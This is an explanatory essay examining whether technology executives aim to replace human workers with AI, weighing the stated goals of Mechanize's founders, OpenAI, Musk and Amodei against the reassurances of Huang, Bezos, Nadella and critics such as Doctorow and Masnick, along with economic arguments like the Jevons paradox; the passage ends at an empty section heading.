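# Do technology executives aim to replace human workers with AI? The claim, the evidence, and the critics' picture of products without employees or customers

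## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work that people are paid to do, such as writing software, answering customers' questions and translating documents. The people who build and fund these systems disagree publicly about what should happen to those workers. Some founders and investors say machines should eventually do all paid work. Others say they are making tools for workers and do not want to replace anyone. Critics of the industry often disbelieve these denials, and some think the real attraction for executives is a business with nobody in it who can argue back.

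The charge that technology executives aim to replace human workers combines two claims that people tend to treat as one. The first is that executives want a company that produces goods and services with few or no employees. The second is that they picture a business that does not depend on real customers, meaning people with wages to spend and opinions about what they buy. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic who works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights nonprofit, makes both claims in *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"* (2026), where he describes a "solipsistic fantasy of a world without people". In this fantasy, the people who buy, make or supply things are only statistics, and a boss imagines a product and receives it without meeting anyone who knows how to make it.

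The two halves of the claim need separate evidence, because a warehouse owner might want to get rid of every worker and still want as many shoppers as possible. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff connects the two in *When AIs become consumers* by asking who will buy anything if no employees are earning money.

### Automation, augmentation and a call centre

Automation means having a machine do a task that a person used to do for pay. Augmentation means giving workers a tool that increases what they can do, while they keep doing the job. The MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) illustrate the difference with electrical work in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. An electric cable stripper lets an electrician wire a building faster, whereas a robot that installs cable by itself takes over the wiring.

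Full automation is a much bigger idea, a state in which machines can do all, or nearly all, paid work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, comes close to it in defining artificial general intelligence, its long-term goal, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition covers most work rather than all of it, and machines could meet it without being given the jobs, but it does measure AI against the work that people now do for money. Supporters of full automation put much of their hope in AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps by themselves. An older chatbot might suggest an answer to a call-centre worker, while an agent could look up the order, issue the refund and write to the customer.

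Suppose a call centre employs 100 people at $50,000 a year each and buys a tool that lets each of them take 25% more calls. The owner can keep all 100 and answer 25% more calls, or employ 80 to answer the same number as before and save $1 million a year. Payroll per call falls by a fifth either way. The tool augments every remaining worker in both cases, so only the owner's choice gives any clue to the owner's aim.

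Even the owner's choice is an imperfect clue. If callers have been hanging up after long waits and the owner cuts 20 people anyway, the owner evidently prefers saving money to improving service. If there are no extra calls to answer, the cut may show only that demand is flat. Replacement can also happen more slowly, without dismissals. If calls grow by 25% over a few years and the same 100 people answer them, the owner never hires the 25 others the centre would once have needed.

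The owner may also not care about the calls. Doctorow (2026) describes firms that used Indian call-centre workers who had no authority to solve a caller's problem, then replaced them with chatbots that could not solve it either. Doctorow takes "We used an AI to do this" as an admission that the firm never wanted to do the job. That reading fits a complaints line better than an order line.

An executive who promises to augment workers describes a tool but leaves open what will happen to jobs and pay. Acemoglu and colleagues consider the effect of such tools on workers ambiguous. For example, if the price of cable installation falls faster than output rises, installers earn less. They also compare two phone-style assistants for low-wage workers. Empowerment Companion coaches custodial workers through their tasks, while Amazon uses Amazon Flex to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. The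 economists guess that the underlying technology is similar and attribute the difference to "intention rather than technology". They infer the intention from how much freedom each app leaves the worker, and acknowledge that employers might find it more profitable to run Empowerment Companion like Flex.

Automation is not bad by definition. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves point out that diabetics can now measure their own blood glucose cheaply because a machine does what once took an expert. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *wtf is pro worker ai*, doubting that people should want human expertise to rise in value at all, since Autor himself describes expertise as a scarce capability.

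### Developers, investors and employers

"Technology executives" usually lumps together the developers who build AI systems, the investors who fund them and the employers who buy them. The call centre's $1 million shows how their interests differ. In a lecture that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Doctorow said AI companies promise investors that your boss will fire you, keep half your salary and give the other half to the AI company. On those terms, the call centre's owner and the AI developer would each get $500,000.

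Whether AI developers profit from dismissals depends on how they charge. If a call centre cuts 20 of its 100 workers, a developer that sells one subscription per worker loses 20 subscriptions. A developer that charges for every call does best if all 100 stay and answer more calls. Only a developer that charges for calls handled without a human earns more as workers leave. Acemoglu is pessimistic about where most of the industry falls. At a panel reported by MIT Sloan, the university's business school, he said that tech companies' business models "are not really aligned" with helping workers. The panel attributed this to most large vendors profiting from automation, scale and data capture. Money is also not the only motive. Acemoglu and colleagues think that AI researchers are strongly drawn to the ideal of building machines that exceed all human capabilities, and that this steers development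 towards automation even where tools for workers might be profitable.

Investors want their stakes to gain value, which can happen long before any call centre changes its staffing. Doctorow's lecture refers to a $13 trillion growth story from the bank Morgan Stanley. An investor can profit by buying early and selling to others who believe that story, whether or not it comes true. Doctorow sees a second attraction, reported in Jacobin's interview *Is There Life After AI?* (2026). Investors can normally buy expertise only when experts agree to work for them, but AI appears to make it available for money alone, so that nobody has to persuade the one pharmacologist who understands a narrow field to take the job.

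Employers want more output or lower costs, and they want to pay little for the tool, so they would like to shrink the developer's half of the salary. MIT Sloan has described much corporate adoption of AI as an effort to do existing tasks faster, cheaper or with fewer people, and only the last of these aims requires a smaller staff. But employers can also have reasons to automate that have little to do with efficiency. Acemoglu and colleagues note that managers in conflict with a union may automate to strengthen their bargaining position. When workers earn more than they could elsewhere, managers can shift that surplus, which economists call a rent, to shareholders by making the workers easier to replace. This can raise profit even when it reduces output. For example, a firm that sells $100 million of goods and spends $60 million on production makes a profit of $40 million. If machines cut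 sales to $95 million and costs to $50 million, its profit rises to $45 million.

Some companies belong to all three groups. Amazon builds AI, invests in other AI companies and employs a very large warehouse staff. Suppliers also have their own interests. In a hostile account, *On the sincerity of AI bosses* (2026), Doctorow says that when AI labs began calling for a halt to development, the chief executive of their chip supplier, Nvidia, started describing the chips as equipment for ordinary cloud software.

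### Four senses of "aim"

A person in any of these groups can "aim" to replace workers in four different senses.

| Sense | What the person is doing | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared goal | Wants replacement and says so | The founders of the start-up Mechanize say openly that they want full automation | Consistent public statements, with products and spending to match |
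| Business means | Wants profit and gets it by cutting jobs | The call-centre owner dismisses 20 people to save $1 million | Internal plans that count saved wages as the return; cuts while work is still waiting |
| Side effect | Foresees job losses without seeking them | A developer builds a translation tool for travellers and expects translators to lose work | Designs and budgets that would be the same if no one lost a job; efforts to limit the losses |
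| Sales story | Promises replacement to buyers or investors, whether or not it happens | A vendor says a chatbot can do all 100 jobs and has never tested it on one | Investor pitches that outrun the vendor's own test results; a vendor still hiring for jobs its product supposedly does |

One way to tell them apart is to ask how each would react if the jobs survived. Someone whose declared goal was to replace workers would have failed. The call-centre owner would be content to save $1 million on rent instead, the maker of the translation tool might be relieved, and the vendor would keep selling. One company can include several of these people. Doctorow thinks that sincere believers in superintelligence share boardrooms with cynics who use the belief to sell software, and that each group thinks it is using the other.

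Many critics allege that executives secretly wish to replace workers, and a hidden wish fits none of the four neatly. It would be easiest to see where acting on it costs the company money. Doctorow (2026), in *Taylorism and AI's shared sales-pitch*, says that bosses who normally demand a business case for everything insist on AI even when it adds expense and lowers quality. If that is right, saving money cannot be their whole reason, though they might be betting that the tools will improve.

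### Forecasts, denials and other evidence

Executives often predict large job losses, and critics often quote these predictions as confessions. But a prediction is compatible with all four senses. The founder with a declared goal makes it hopefully, the vendor makes it to close a sale, and someone who dreads the outcome may make it as a warning. The AI-education company DeepLearning.AI acknowledges in *CEOs Look to AI to Replace Workers* that outsiders can hardly tell executives who are sincerely preparing for change from those reassuring shareholders or seeking publicity.

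Philosophers distinguish between intending a harm and foreseeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* sets out the principle that a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to cause as a means. The encyclopedia traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence provided the defender does not intend the killing. But the distinction helps AI companies less than it may seem to. A bus company's carbon dioxide emissions are a side effect, because the company would run just as well without them. A developer whose customers pay out of the wages they save would have no revenue if they saved no wages, so the job cuts are its means of making money rather than a side effect.

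Denials are no better evidence than forecasts, because executives have reason to issue them whether or not they want to replace workers. For example, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), on Amazon's website, presents a warehouse robot and an AI agent that "work alongside" employees. But the New York Times saw internal documents in which, according to the technology site TechSpot, Amazon's robotics team aimed to automate 75% of operations. The team expected to do without 160,000 positions by 2027 and hoped that robots would fill more than 600,000 US positions by 2033. According to the Times report, which a university blog excerpts under the title *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, the staff behind the documents considered avoiding the words "automation" and "A.I." and calling a robot a "cobot".

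Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and gave one group's view. It denied telling executives to avoid any terms and said it planned to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season, but would not say how many of those jobs were permanent. The public and private accounts can both be true, because Amazon could keep every current employee working alongside robots and still avoid hiring 600,000 more. Internal plans are better evidence than press releases because they are not written for the public, but the company may not adopt a team's plan, and an adopted plan may not work. By February 2026 Amazon had stopped using the robot, Blue Jay, in its operations.

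Even dismissals, which seem to be the strongest evidence, can be interpreted in more than one way. A firm may blame AI for cuts it made for other reasons, a practice critics call AI washing. Doctorow suggests that AI companies fire their own programmers partly to impress buyers, which would make even real dismissals partly marketing.

Doctorow thinks we should stop asking about motives. Over a century ago, Frederick Winslow Taylor sold factory owners a system for timing and dictating workers' every movement. Doctorow does not know whether Taylor believed in it, thinks it makes no difference, and considers selling AI the same trade. This follows the management consultant Stafford Beer's maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does", which is a reasonable view for someone who has lost a job. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*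 (the acronym stands for Beer's maxim), objects that it erases the difference between a purpose and a side effect, and lets critics call whichever effect they like least the purpose. Alexander adds that knowing a system's purpose helps to predict its behaviour, even when it keeps failing at that purpose. Suppose the call centre's owner replaces all the staff with a chatbot, and the complaints end up costing more than the payroll did. An owner who wanted to save money will start hiring again, while one who wanted no staff will put up with the complaints.

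## People who say openly that full automation is the goal

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded the San Francisco company Mechanize in April 2025 to enable "the full automation of the economy". The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* quotes Besiroglu as saying, "Our goal is to fully automate work." All three founders came from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures what AI models can do and forecasts their economic effects.

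In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, their founding statement, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) called the market "absurdly large" because workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the US and about $60 trillion worldwide. Sellers of AI would collect much less than that. If a machine did a $50,000 job for $10,000, the seller would receive only $10,000, and competition might push the price lower. But 1% of $60 trillion is $600 billion a year, so the founders could be wrong by a wide margin and still have an enormous market. That money would come out of saved wages, so replacing workers is how Mechanize would make money as well as its declared goal.

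The backers include Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub; Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who has interviewed the founders about their views.

The public reaction was hostile. Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Holly Elmore, director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor, and that other critics suspected Epoch AI's research had been helping developers build more powerful models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *You Better Mechanize*, attributes the sceptical response to people "worried AI might kill everyone". These critics were angry mainly about safety, and about researchers they had thought were on their side. Dyos adds that economists and policy experts had already criticised similar start-ups over the prospect of mass unemployment.

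### How Mechanize trains AI agents

Mechanize says it builds simulated workplaces, sells them to the leading AI labs and trains no models itself. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, lists the three parts of each simulation: a prompt, a working body of code and a grader that decides whether the agent succeeded. For example, an agent might receive the code of a shopping site and an instruction to add a box for discount vouchers. The agent edits the code, and the grader tests the result. The lab then adjusts the model to make the actions in its high-scoring attempts more likely, and repeats the process many times. Engineers call this reinforcement learning.

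At Mechanize, a single engineer thinks of each task, devises a way to grade it without a human judge, and then checks why the best current models find it hard. The company expects tasks to grow until they need teams of engineers, and it expects to automate parts of this work too.

Mechanize's founders started with software because a computer can grade code. But in their announcement they promised to simulate everything people do at work, including tasks with no clear criteria for success, coordination with colleagues and interruptions. A program can check whether a voucher box works much more easily than whether a manager handled a grievance well, so Mechanize's success with code is weak evidence that its method will work for management or nursing.

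In May 2026 the company released a longer test, GBA Eval. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), agents have 24 hours to write from scratch a program that imitates Nintendo's Game Boy Advance console. This is much closer to a real project than fixing one bug, though a grader can still check the program against the console.

Business Insider reported in August 2026 that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize, which had about 35 employees and had raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation earlier that year. Google wanted to hire some of the staff and license the technology non-exclusively. It had completed the hiring deal by 12 September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, more than ten engineers had reportedly moved there too, and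 Guive Assadi had become chief executive of the remaining company. Mechanize was expected to continue its other business.

Mechanize still stated this goal at the time of its talks with Google. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) quotes the company's website from that month: "our long-term goal is the full automation of valuable work across the economy". Google mainly wanted better coding models, so it could pay for a step towards full automation without sharing the goal.

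Mechanize has also advertised for software engineers while trying to automate software engineering. This is consistent with the founders' account, because they said at the launch that current models were unreliable and could not carry out long plans "without going off the rails".

### Growth and income without jobs

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect automating all labour to cause explosive economic growth. Economists usually explain the link by the scarcity of workers. A factory that doubles its machines but not its staff gets less than double the output, because nobody is free to run the extra machines. If machines could also do the workers' part, doubling the machines would double the output, and the owners could spend some of it on more machines. Suppose $100 of machines makes $30 of goods a year, $5 of the machines wears out and the owners spend $15 on new ones. Machines and output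 then grow by 10% a year, doubling in a little over seven years. Rich economies usually take decades to double. This calculation assumes that owners keep reinvesting and that energy, land and minerals do not run short.

This also explains why the founders want full automation and not just very good tools. If a machine takes over nine of the ten hours in a job, the worker can finish at most ten jobs in the time that one used to take. If the machine takes over the last hour too, output depends only on the number of machines.

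*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the same point about cleaning. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

The founders value growth partly because they expect automated research to produce cures that greatly extend people's lives and perhaps end chronic pain. About 60 million people die each year. If the founders are right, a government that held back automation for a decade to protect jobs would also hold back treatments that might have saved some of them. Many people also dislike their jobs and work because they need the money, and they might gladly take the money without the job. This is the strongest argument for full automation, and it does not depend on contempt for workers.

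It does depend on people having an income when they no longer have wages. Dyos quotes two answers that Besiroglu gave to the news site TechCrunch. The first was that wages would rise, because people would be "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform". The worker with one hour left in the example above might earn more, since ten jobs now depend on that hour. But Mechanize aims to automate that hour too, so this answer applies only until the company reaches its goal.

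Besiroglu's second answer was that people also live on "rents, dividends, and government welfare". This answer does fit full automation. A retired couple with a paid-off house and a pension fund already live roughly this way. A 25-year-old tenant with no savings would have only welfare, and economic growth alone does not guarantee that governments would pay enough.

In *The future of AI is already written*, the founders conclude that the benefits "will likely far exceed the costs", but they do not estimate the costs or explain how the benefits would reach people who own little. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a reader who shares much of their determinism complains that they argue at length for the inevitability of automation but give only a paragraph and a half to why it would be good. The complaint is fair, because the founders make a serious argument that full automation would make the world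 richer but offer much less support for the idea that it would make most people richer.

### Whether someone else would do it anyway

The founders' other main argument is that full automation will come whoever builds it. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can slow but not stop from reaching the valley. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, several people tend to reach the next at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies that had no contact with one another also developed similar technologies and institutions. Hernán Cortés found irrigated farms, currency and professional armies among the Aztecs.

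Barnett and his co-founders acknowledge apparent counterexamples. The United States nearly gave up building nuclear power stations, but they reply that coal and gas could do the same job. Countries have refrained from cloning people, but they argue that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Nuclear weapons had no substitute and gave an immediate advantage, so many countries built them. They conclude that nobody can prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming gains. They put full automation in this class because they think any country that refused it would soon fall far behind.

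The historical evidence supports a weaker claim than the one they make. Lists of simultaneous inventions necessarily leave out the technologies that societies could have developed but never did. The Aztecs had no iron tools and did not use wheeled vehicles, yet they were far ahead of many iron-using societies in building cities, which counts against the claim that societies develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. Even nuclear weapons are a mixed case, because governments failed to stop the bomb from existing but have had considerable success in limiting who has it and what they do with it. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many more could have built them, and none has used one in war since 1945. Similar limits could matter a great deal to workers, because a machine that could do every job in a call centre doesn't harm anyone there until an employer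 installs it.

Much also depends on whether AI tools can substitute for full automation. If very good tools gave a country most of the gains, a ban on fully replacing workers might be about as easy to sustain as restrictions on nuclear power. If fully automated economies grew many times faster, the ban would be as hard to keep as a promise not to build the bomb while a rival was building one. The founders expect the second case because of their cleaning example. That reasoning is good where the remaining human work limits output, but weaker where customers want a person, as many patients and parents do.

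Several critics object to the determinism itself. Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose which technologies to develop first, even if they cannot stop all of them. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Jan Kulveit grants that humanity does not coordinate well now but thinks it could learn to. Coordination would weaken the competition argument, because countries that all agreed to limit automation would not fall behind one another, as a country that renounced it alone would. *Human agency at stake* discusses another reply, based on the view that a few events shape history far more than the rest. If so, the people who run AI companies may be among those whose choices matter.

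Inevitability would also not settle who deserves blame. The founders say the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it, but hastening it matters to anyone who is working now. For a 50-year-old translator, ten more years of paid work is most of the rest of a career. Gray was so close behind Bell that the telephone would have arrived at nearly the same time without Bell. But a developer whose nearest rival is five years behind brings the change five years sooner, and deserves both the credit for five more years of cures and the blame for five years of lost wages.

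Google's offer is some evidence of how replaceable Mechanize was. A company with thousands of engineers would be unlikely to discuss paying $1.5 billion for something it could quickly make itself, but Google was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in coding and may have been willing to pay to save a few months. My best guess is that Mechanize has brought full automation forward by months at most, so its founders are partly responsible for it but far from decisive.

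### When the founders expect it

The founders have been more cautious about timing than their slogan suggests. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, meaning Erdil thought it was as likely to happen before then as after. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve so fast that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other debater, put that chance above 50%.

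When the founders launched Mechanize, Erdil told Patel that machines would need about 30 years, until roughly 2055, to do everything a person can do remotely. Besiroglu guessed about five years sooner. The 2040 forecast, made 19 months later, is for full automation, which is at least as demanding a standard, so Erdil's expected date became at least 15 years earlier.

Barnett had always expected faster change than Erdil. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* introduces a podcast in which their timelines for milestones such as sustained economic growth above 5% a year differed by a factor of two or three. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, which its poster had not checked against the recording, Barnett expected AI to transform growth in 10 to 15 years and Erdil in 30 or more. They still started a company together to speed up automation, so their goal does not depend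 on believing that it is imminent.

### OpenAI's definition and Elon Musk's forecasts

OpenAI's goal is less explicit. Its 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and commits the company to trying to build such systems and to making them benefit everyone. OpenAI has therefore declared the goal of building machines that could replace most workers, while replacing them is a foreseeable by-product, or a way to earn revenue where customers pay for the systems out of saved wages.

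The definition has lost some of its authority. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that artificial general intelligence was "not a super useful term", partly because people define it in so many ways. OpenAI also promised in the charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building such a system first, and to help that rival instead. The promise implies that OpenAI did not see the race as unstoppable and thought its own choices could affect it.

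Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, mostly makes predictions. In November 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that a time would come when nobody needed a job, though people could have one for personal satisfaction. Two years later, at an investment forum in Washington, Musk predicted that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years, and compared it to growing vegetables that one could buy in a shop. Fortune called this idea a "fantasy" in a headline in early 2026, while reporting that a British minister wanted a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

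Musk has not always sounded pleased about the prospect. In March 2023 he signed an open letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and asked whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". He announced xAI four months later. A person can expect a future, fear it and invest in it at the same time, so neither his forecasts nor the letter proves that he wants jobs to disappear.

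But Musk is also forecasting demand for a product that Tesla wants to sell, the humanoid robot Optimus, which is still in development. His pay plan, which Tesla's shareholders approved in November 2025, includes a target of a million robots. If the forecast helps Tesla's share price, it works as a sales pitch whether or not Musk believes it. Work would also be "optional" only for people who have another income. If machines did every job, people without one would need work and be unable to find it, which is the hardest part of the forecast.

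## Executives who say replacement is not their aim

Most people who run large AI companies say they do not share Mechanize's goal, but they disagree about what will happen to jobs. Some expect heavy job losses and say they warn about them so that others can prepare. Others expect AI to leave people with at least as much work as they have now. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil calls these camps the alarmed and the excited, and adds a third, the patient, who think AI will change work gradually over several decades.

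### Dario Amodei's warnings

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the best-known of the executives alarmed about AI's effect on jobs. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Unemployment was then a little over 4%, and 20% would mean about 34 million people out of work. In the same interview, reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said AI companies had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". A day later he told CNN that AI would get better at what everyone does, "including what I do" (Duffy).

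A warning like this can also work as an advertisement, and Amodei had spent the day of the Axios interview on stage praising his company's models. Critics accuse him of hype, and he replies that they should ask what happens if the warnings are right. In the same interview, he also suggested that AI companies might hand over about 3% of their revenue for redistribution, which he admitted was against his economic interest.

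Amodei does not conclude that Anthropic should stop developing AI. He told Axios that AI development is like a train that people can steer but not stop. His argument is close to the Mechanize founders' claim that automation is inevitable, except that he regrets the job losses.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei called lasting job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and denied that he was trying to be a "prophet of doom". He said Anthropic helps customers find new sources of revenue for their existing staff, so that they do not use AI only to cut costs. That month Anthropic (2026) wrote in its economic policy framework, "We are not seeking job displacement", but conceded that some displacement might be an intrinsic consequence of the technology.

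This claim that job losses are a side effect is only partly convincing. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei had distinguished customers who use AI for "cost savings" from those who use it for "innovation". According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Amodei acknowledged that any competitive AI company will have to serve some of both. Where customers buy Claude to employ fewer people, replacing workers is a way for Anthropic to make money, as it is for Mechanize, whatever Amodei would prefer.

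The framework goes further than a denial. Anthropic says that if unemployment reached about 10% and the economy could not adapt, it would support government rules to manage how fast firms displace workers. Such rules would probably reduce its own sales. But it wants them to apply to every firm, because a company that slowed down alone would lose the market. The promise also would not take effect until unemployment had more than doubled.

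Anthropic's economists are less alarmed than Amodei. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, who holds that post, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. In September the company published several scenarios for 2030, and *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Axios, 2026) notes that the strongest growth came with the most disruption to office work. In the most extreme scenario, unemployment rises to 11.9%, near the bottom of the range Amodei gave in 2025. The economists did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

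Amodei repeated the warning in November 2026, when he said AI could replace growing numbers of entry-level office workers within five years, according to Puri's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026). If he meant this as a new estimate, the latest date in his forecast has moved from 2030 to 2031. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*, he said in early December that the risk to jobs might limit how fast the United States introduces AI, but he opposed a pause by the US industry alone.

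### Huang, Bezos and Nadella

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense" (Afifi-Sabet 2026, *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). He explained why on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (quoted in Dellinger 2026, *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI*). Huang distinguishes a job from the tasks in it. A radiologist's task is to read scans, but the job is to care for patients. A hospital that can read scans faster can treat more people, and may need more radiologists to do it.

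Huang points out that ten years ago some people were telling students not to become radiologists, and that there is now a shortage. The most famous of them, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. His forecast went wrong because he looked at only one task. But not every job is like radiology. A data-entry clerk mostly enters data, so a machine that can do that task can do most of the job.

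Jeff Bezos, the founder and executive chairman of Amazon, went further than Huang in June 2026, saying that AI would create a labour shortage (Collins, 2026, *AI is going to create a labor shortage*). But an employer who expects workers to become scarce and expensive has more reason to automate, so his prediction is consistent with the plan by Amazon's robotics team to avoid hiring 600,000 people. Bezos could be right about the economy overall while Amazon needs fewer people for each parcel.

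Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, has been more guarded. The headline version of his words in *Quote of the day by Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) is that the industry must do something useful with AI or it will "quickly lose social permission". He was speaking at Davos in January 2026 about the industry's permission to use scarce electricity, not forecasting employment. He came closer to a forecast about employment in a 2025 interview with Patel, where he distinguished knowledge workers from the work they currently do. He thought AI could probably automate today's knowledge work and the workers would move on to something else.

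All three stand to gain from a calm public, since Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers on which AI runs. Their reassurances therefore deserve about as much weight as Amodei's warnings, and the economic argument behind them matters more than who makes it.

### Why cheaper output can mean more jobs

The argument starts with the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth century that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, so steam power became cheaper and people used far more of it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, applies it to lawyers, since more people would buy legal services if AI made them cheaper.

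Suppose a contract takes a lawyer ten hours and costs $1,000, and a town buys 100 contracts a year, which is 1,000 hours of work. AI then does nine of the ten hours for almost nothing, and the price falls to $100. If the town now buys 1,000 contracts, its lawyers are as busy as before, and if it buys more, they need to hire. If it buys only 300, there are 300 hours of work, and the town needs only three in ten of its lawyers. So cheaper output protects jobs in a trade only if demand grows at least as fast as productivity. That is plausible for software, which many firms want and cannot afford, but much less so for tax returns, because a lower price gives people little reason to file more of them.

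In the last case the town spends $30,000 on contracts instead of $100,000, which leaves its residents $70,000 for restaurants, house repairs or anything else. Those businesses may hire people. This is why economists reject the idea that an economy has a fixed number of jobs, so that each one a machine takes is gone for good. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, makes the same point by citing the 145% growth in US employment since 1962. The population also grew a great deal, so the figure shows that the number of jobs can rise along with the number of workers, but not that technology caused the increase.

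New technology also creates new tasks. Solomon cites Goldman Sachs research finding that data centre construction alone has added 200,000 jobs since 2022. David Autor and colleagues have estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 held jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. Rogelberg also cites a 2018 study in which Daron Acemoglu found that the extra demand from higher productivity typically offsets the jobs AI displaces. Acemoglu does not think the offset is automatic, which is partly why he wants companies to build more tools for workers.

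History supports this argument, but the adjustment was slow. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) measured changes in the US job market since 1880 and found that steam power and electricity transformed it over decades. The years from 1990 to 2017, which included the spread of the personal computer and the internet, were less disruptive than any earlier period they measured. When a change takes a few decades, many workers retire and their children train for something else, but when it takes five years, the people who lose their jobs have to adjust themselves.

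The argument assumes that people will remain better than machines, or at least cheaper, at enough tasks. When the town's residents spend their $70,000 at a restaurant, they create jobs only if the restaurant needs human workers. A new occupation helps a displaced lawyer only if AI cannot learn it faster than the lawyer can. The assumption was safe for earlier machines, because a steam engine could not keep the accounts of the factory it powered. AI developers are trying to build systems for which it would not hold, and Amodei described AI in his January essay as a "general labor substitute for humans".

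Partial automation makes it harder to assume that growing demand will preserve jobs, well before machines can do everything. Amodei has invoked Amdahl's law, a principle of computer science that matches the Mechanize founders' point about the last human hour in a job. If AI does 90% of a job instantly, demand must grow tenfold to keep everyone employed, and at 99% it must grow a hundredfold.

Some economists reply with comparative advantage. Even if machines were better than people at everything, there would not be enough of them to do everything, so it would make sense to use them where their advantage is greatest and leave people the rest. The logic is sound, but *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that it doesn't establish how many jobs there would be or what they would pay. For example, if a machine can do an hour of bookkeeping for $2, and anyone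 can rent another one, few clients will pay a human bookkeeper much more than $2. Amodei adds, in a footnote to his June essay, that AI may move too fast for either Jevons's mechanism or comparative advantage to keep up.

People might also keep jobs because customers want a person. OpenAI's Sam Altman made this argument on a podcast in July 2026, saying he would rather deal with a person than an AI "for almost everything", The Next Web reported. This preference would protect teachers and musicians better than people who process insurance claims.

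### Masnick on chief executives who misjudge the tools

Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, objects to replacement on more practical grounds. His Techdirt article *CEOs Who Think AI Replaces Their Employees Are Just Bad CEOs* (2026) describes a chief executive who asks an AI agent to build something, sees that it works, and wonders why the company needs so many people. Masnick argues that this executive has misunderstood what the staff do. Much of their work goes into things bosses rarely see, such as security, legal compliance and making a product usable by disabled customers. He likes and uses AI tools but thinks they help most when workers choose them, and he says firms making huge cuts because of them will soon discover their mistake.

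Masnick borrows part of the diagnosis from Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the cloud-storage company Box. Levie thinks chief executives are especially prone to overrating AI because they are so far from the last stage of the work. A boss who generates a contract with AI has not checked its terms or connected it to the company's earlier agreements. Levie's enthusiasm for AI makes this criticism more credible, but Box charges mainly per user and would lose revenue if its customers laid off workers.

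I find this persuasive as an explanation of why some replacement projects fail. But it doesn't show that bosses aren't trying to replace people, because they can misjudge what a tool can do and try anyway. It also doesn't show that jobs are permanently safe. Masnick concedes that coding agents can sometimes help with the unglamorous work too, and the argument gets weaker as they learn to do more of that work reliably.

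### The change of tone in 2026

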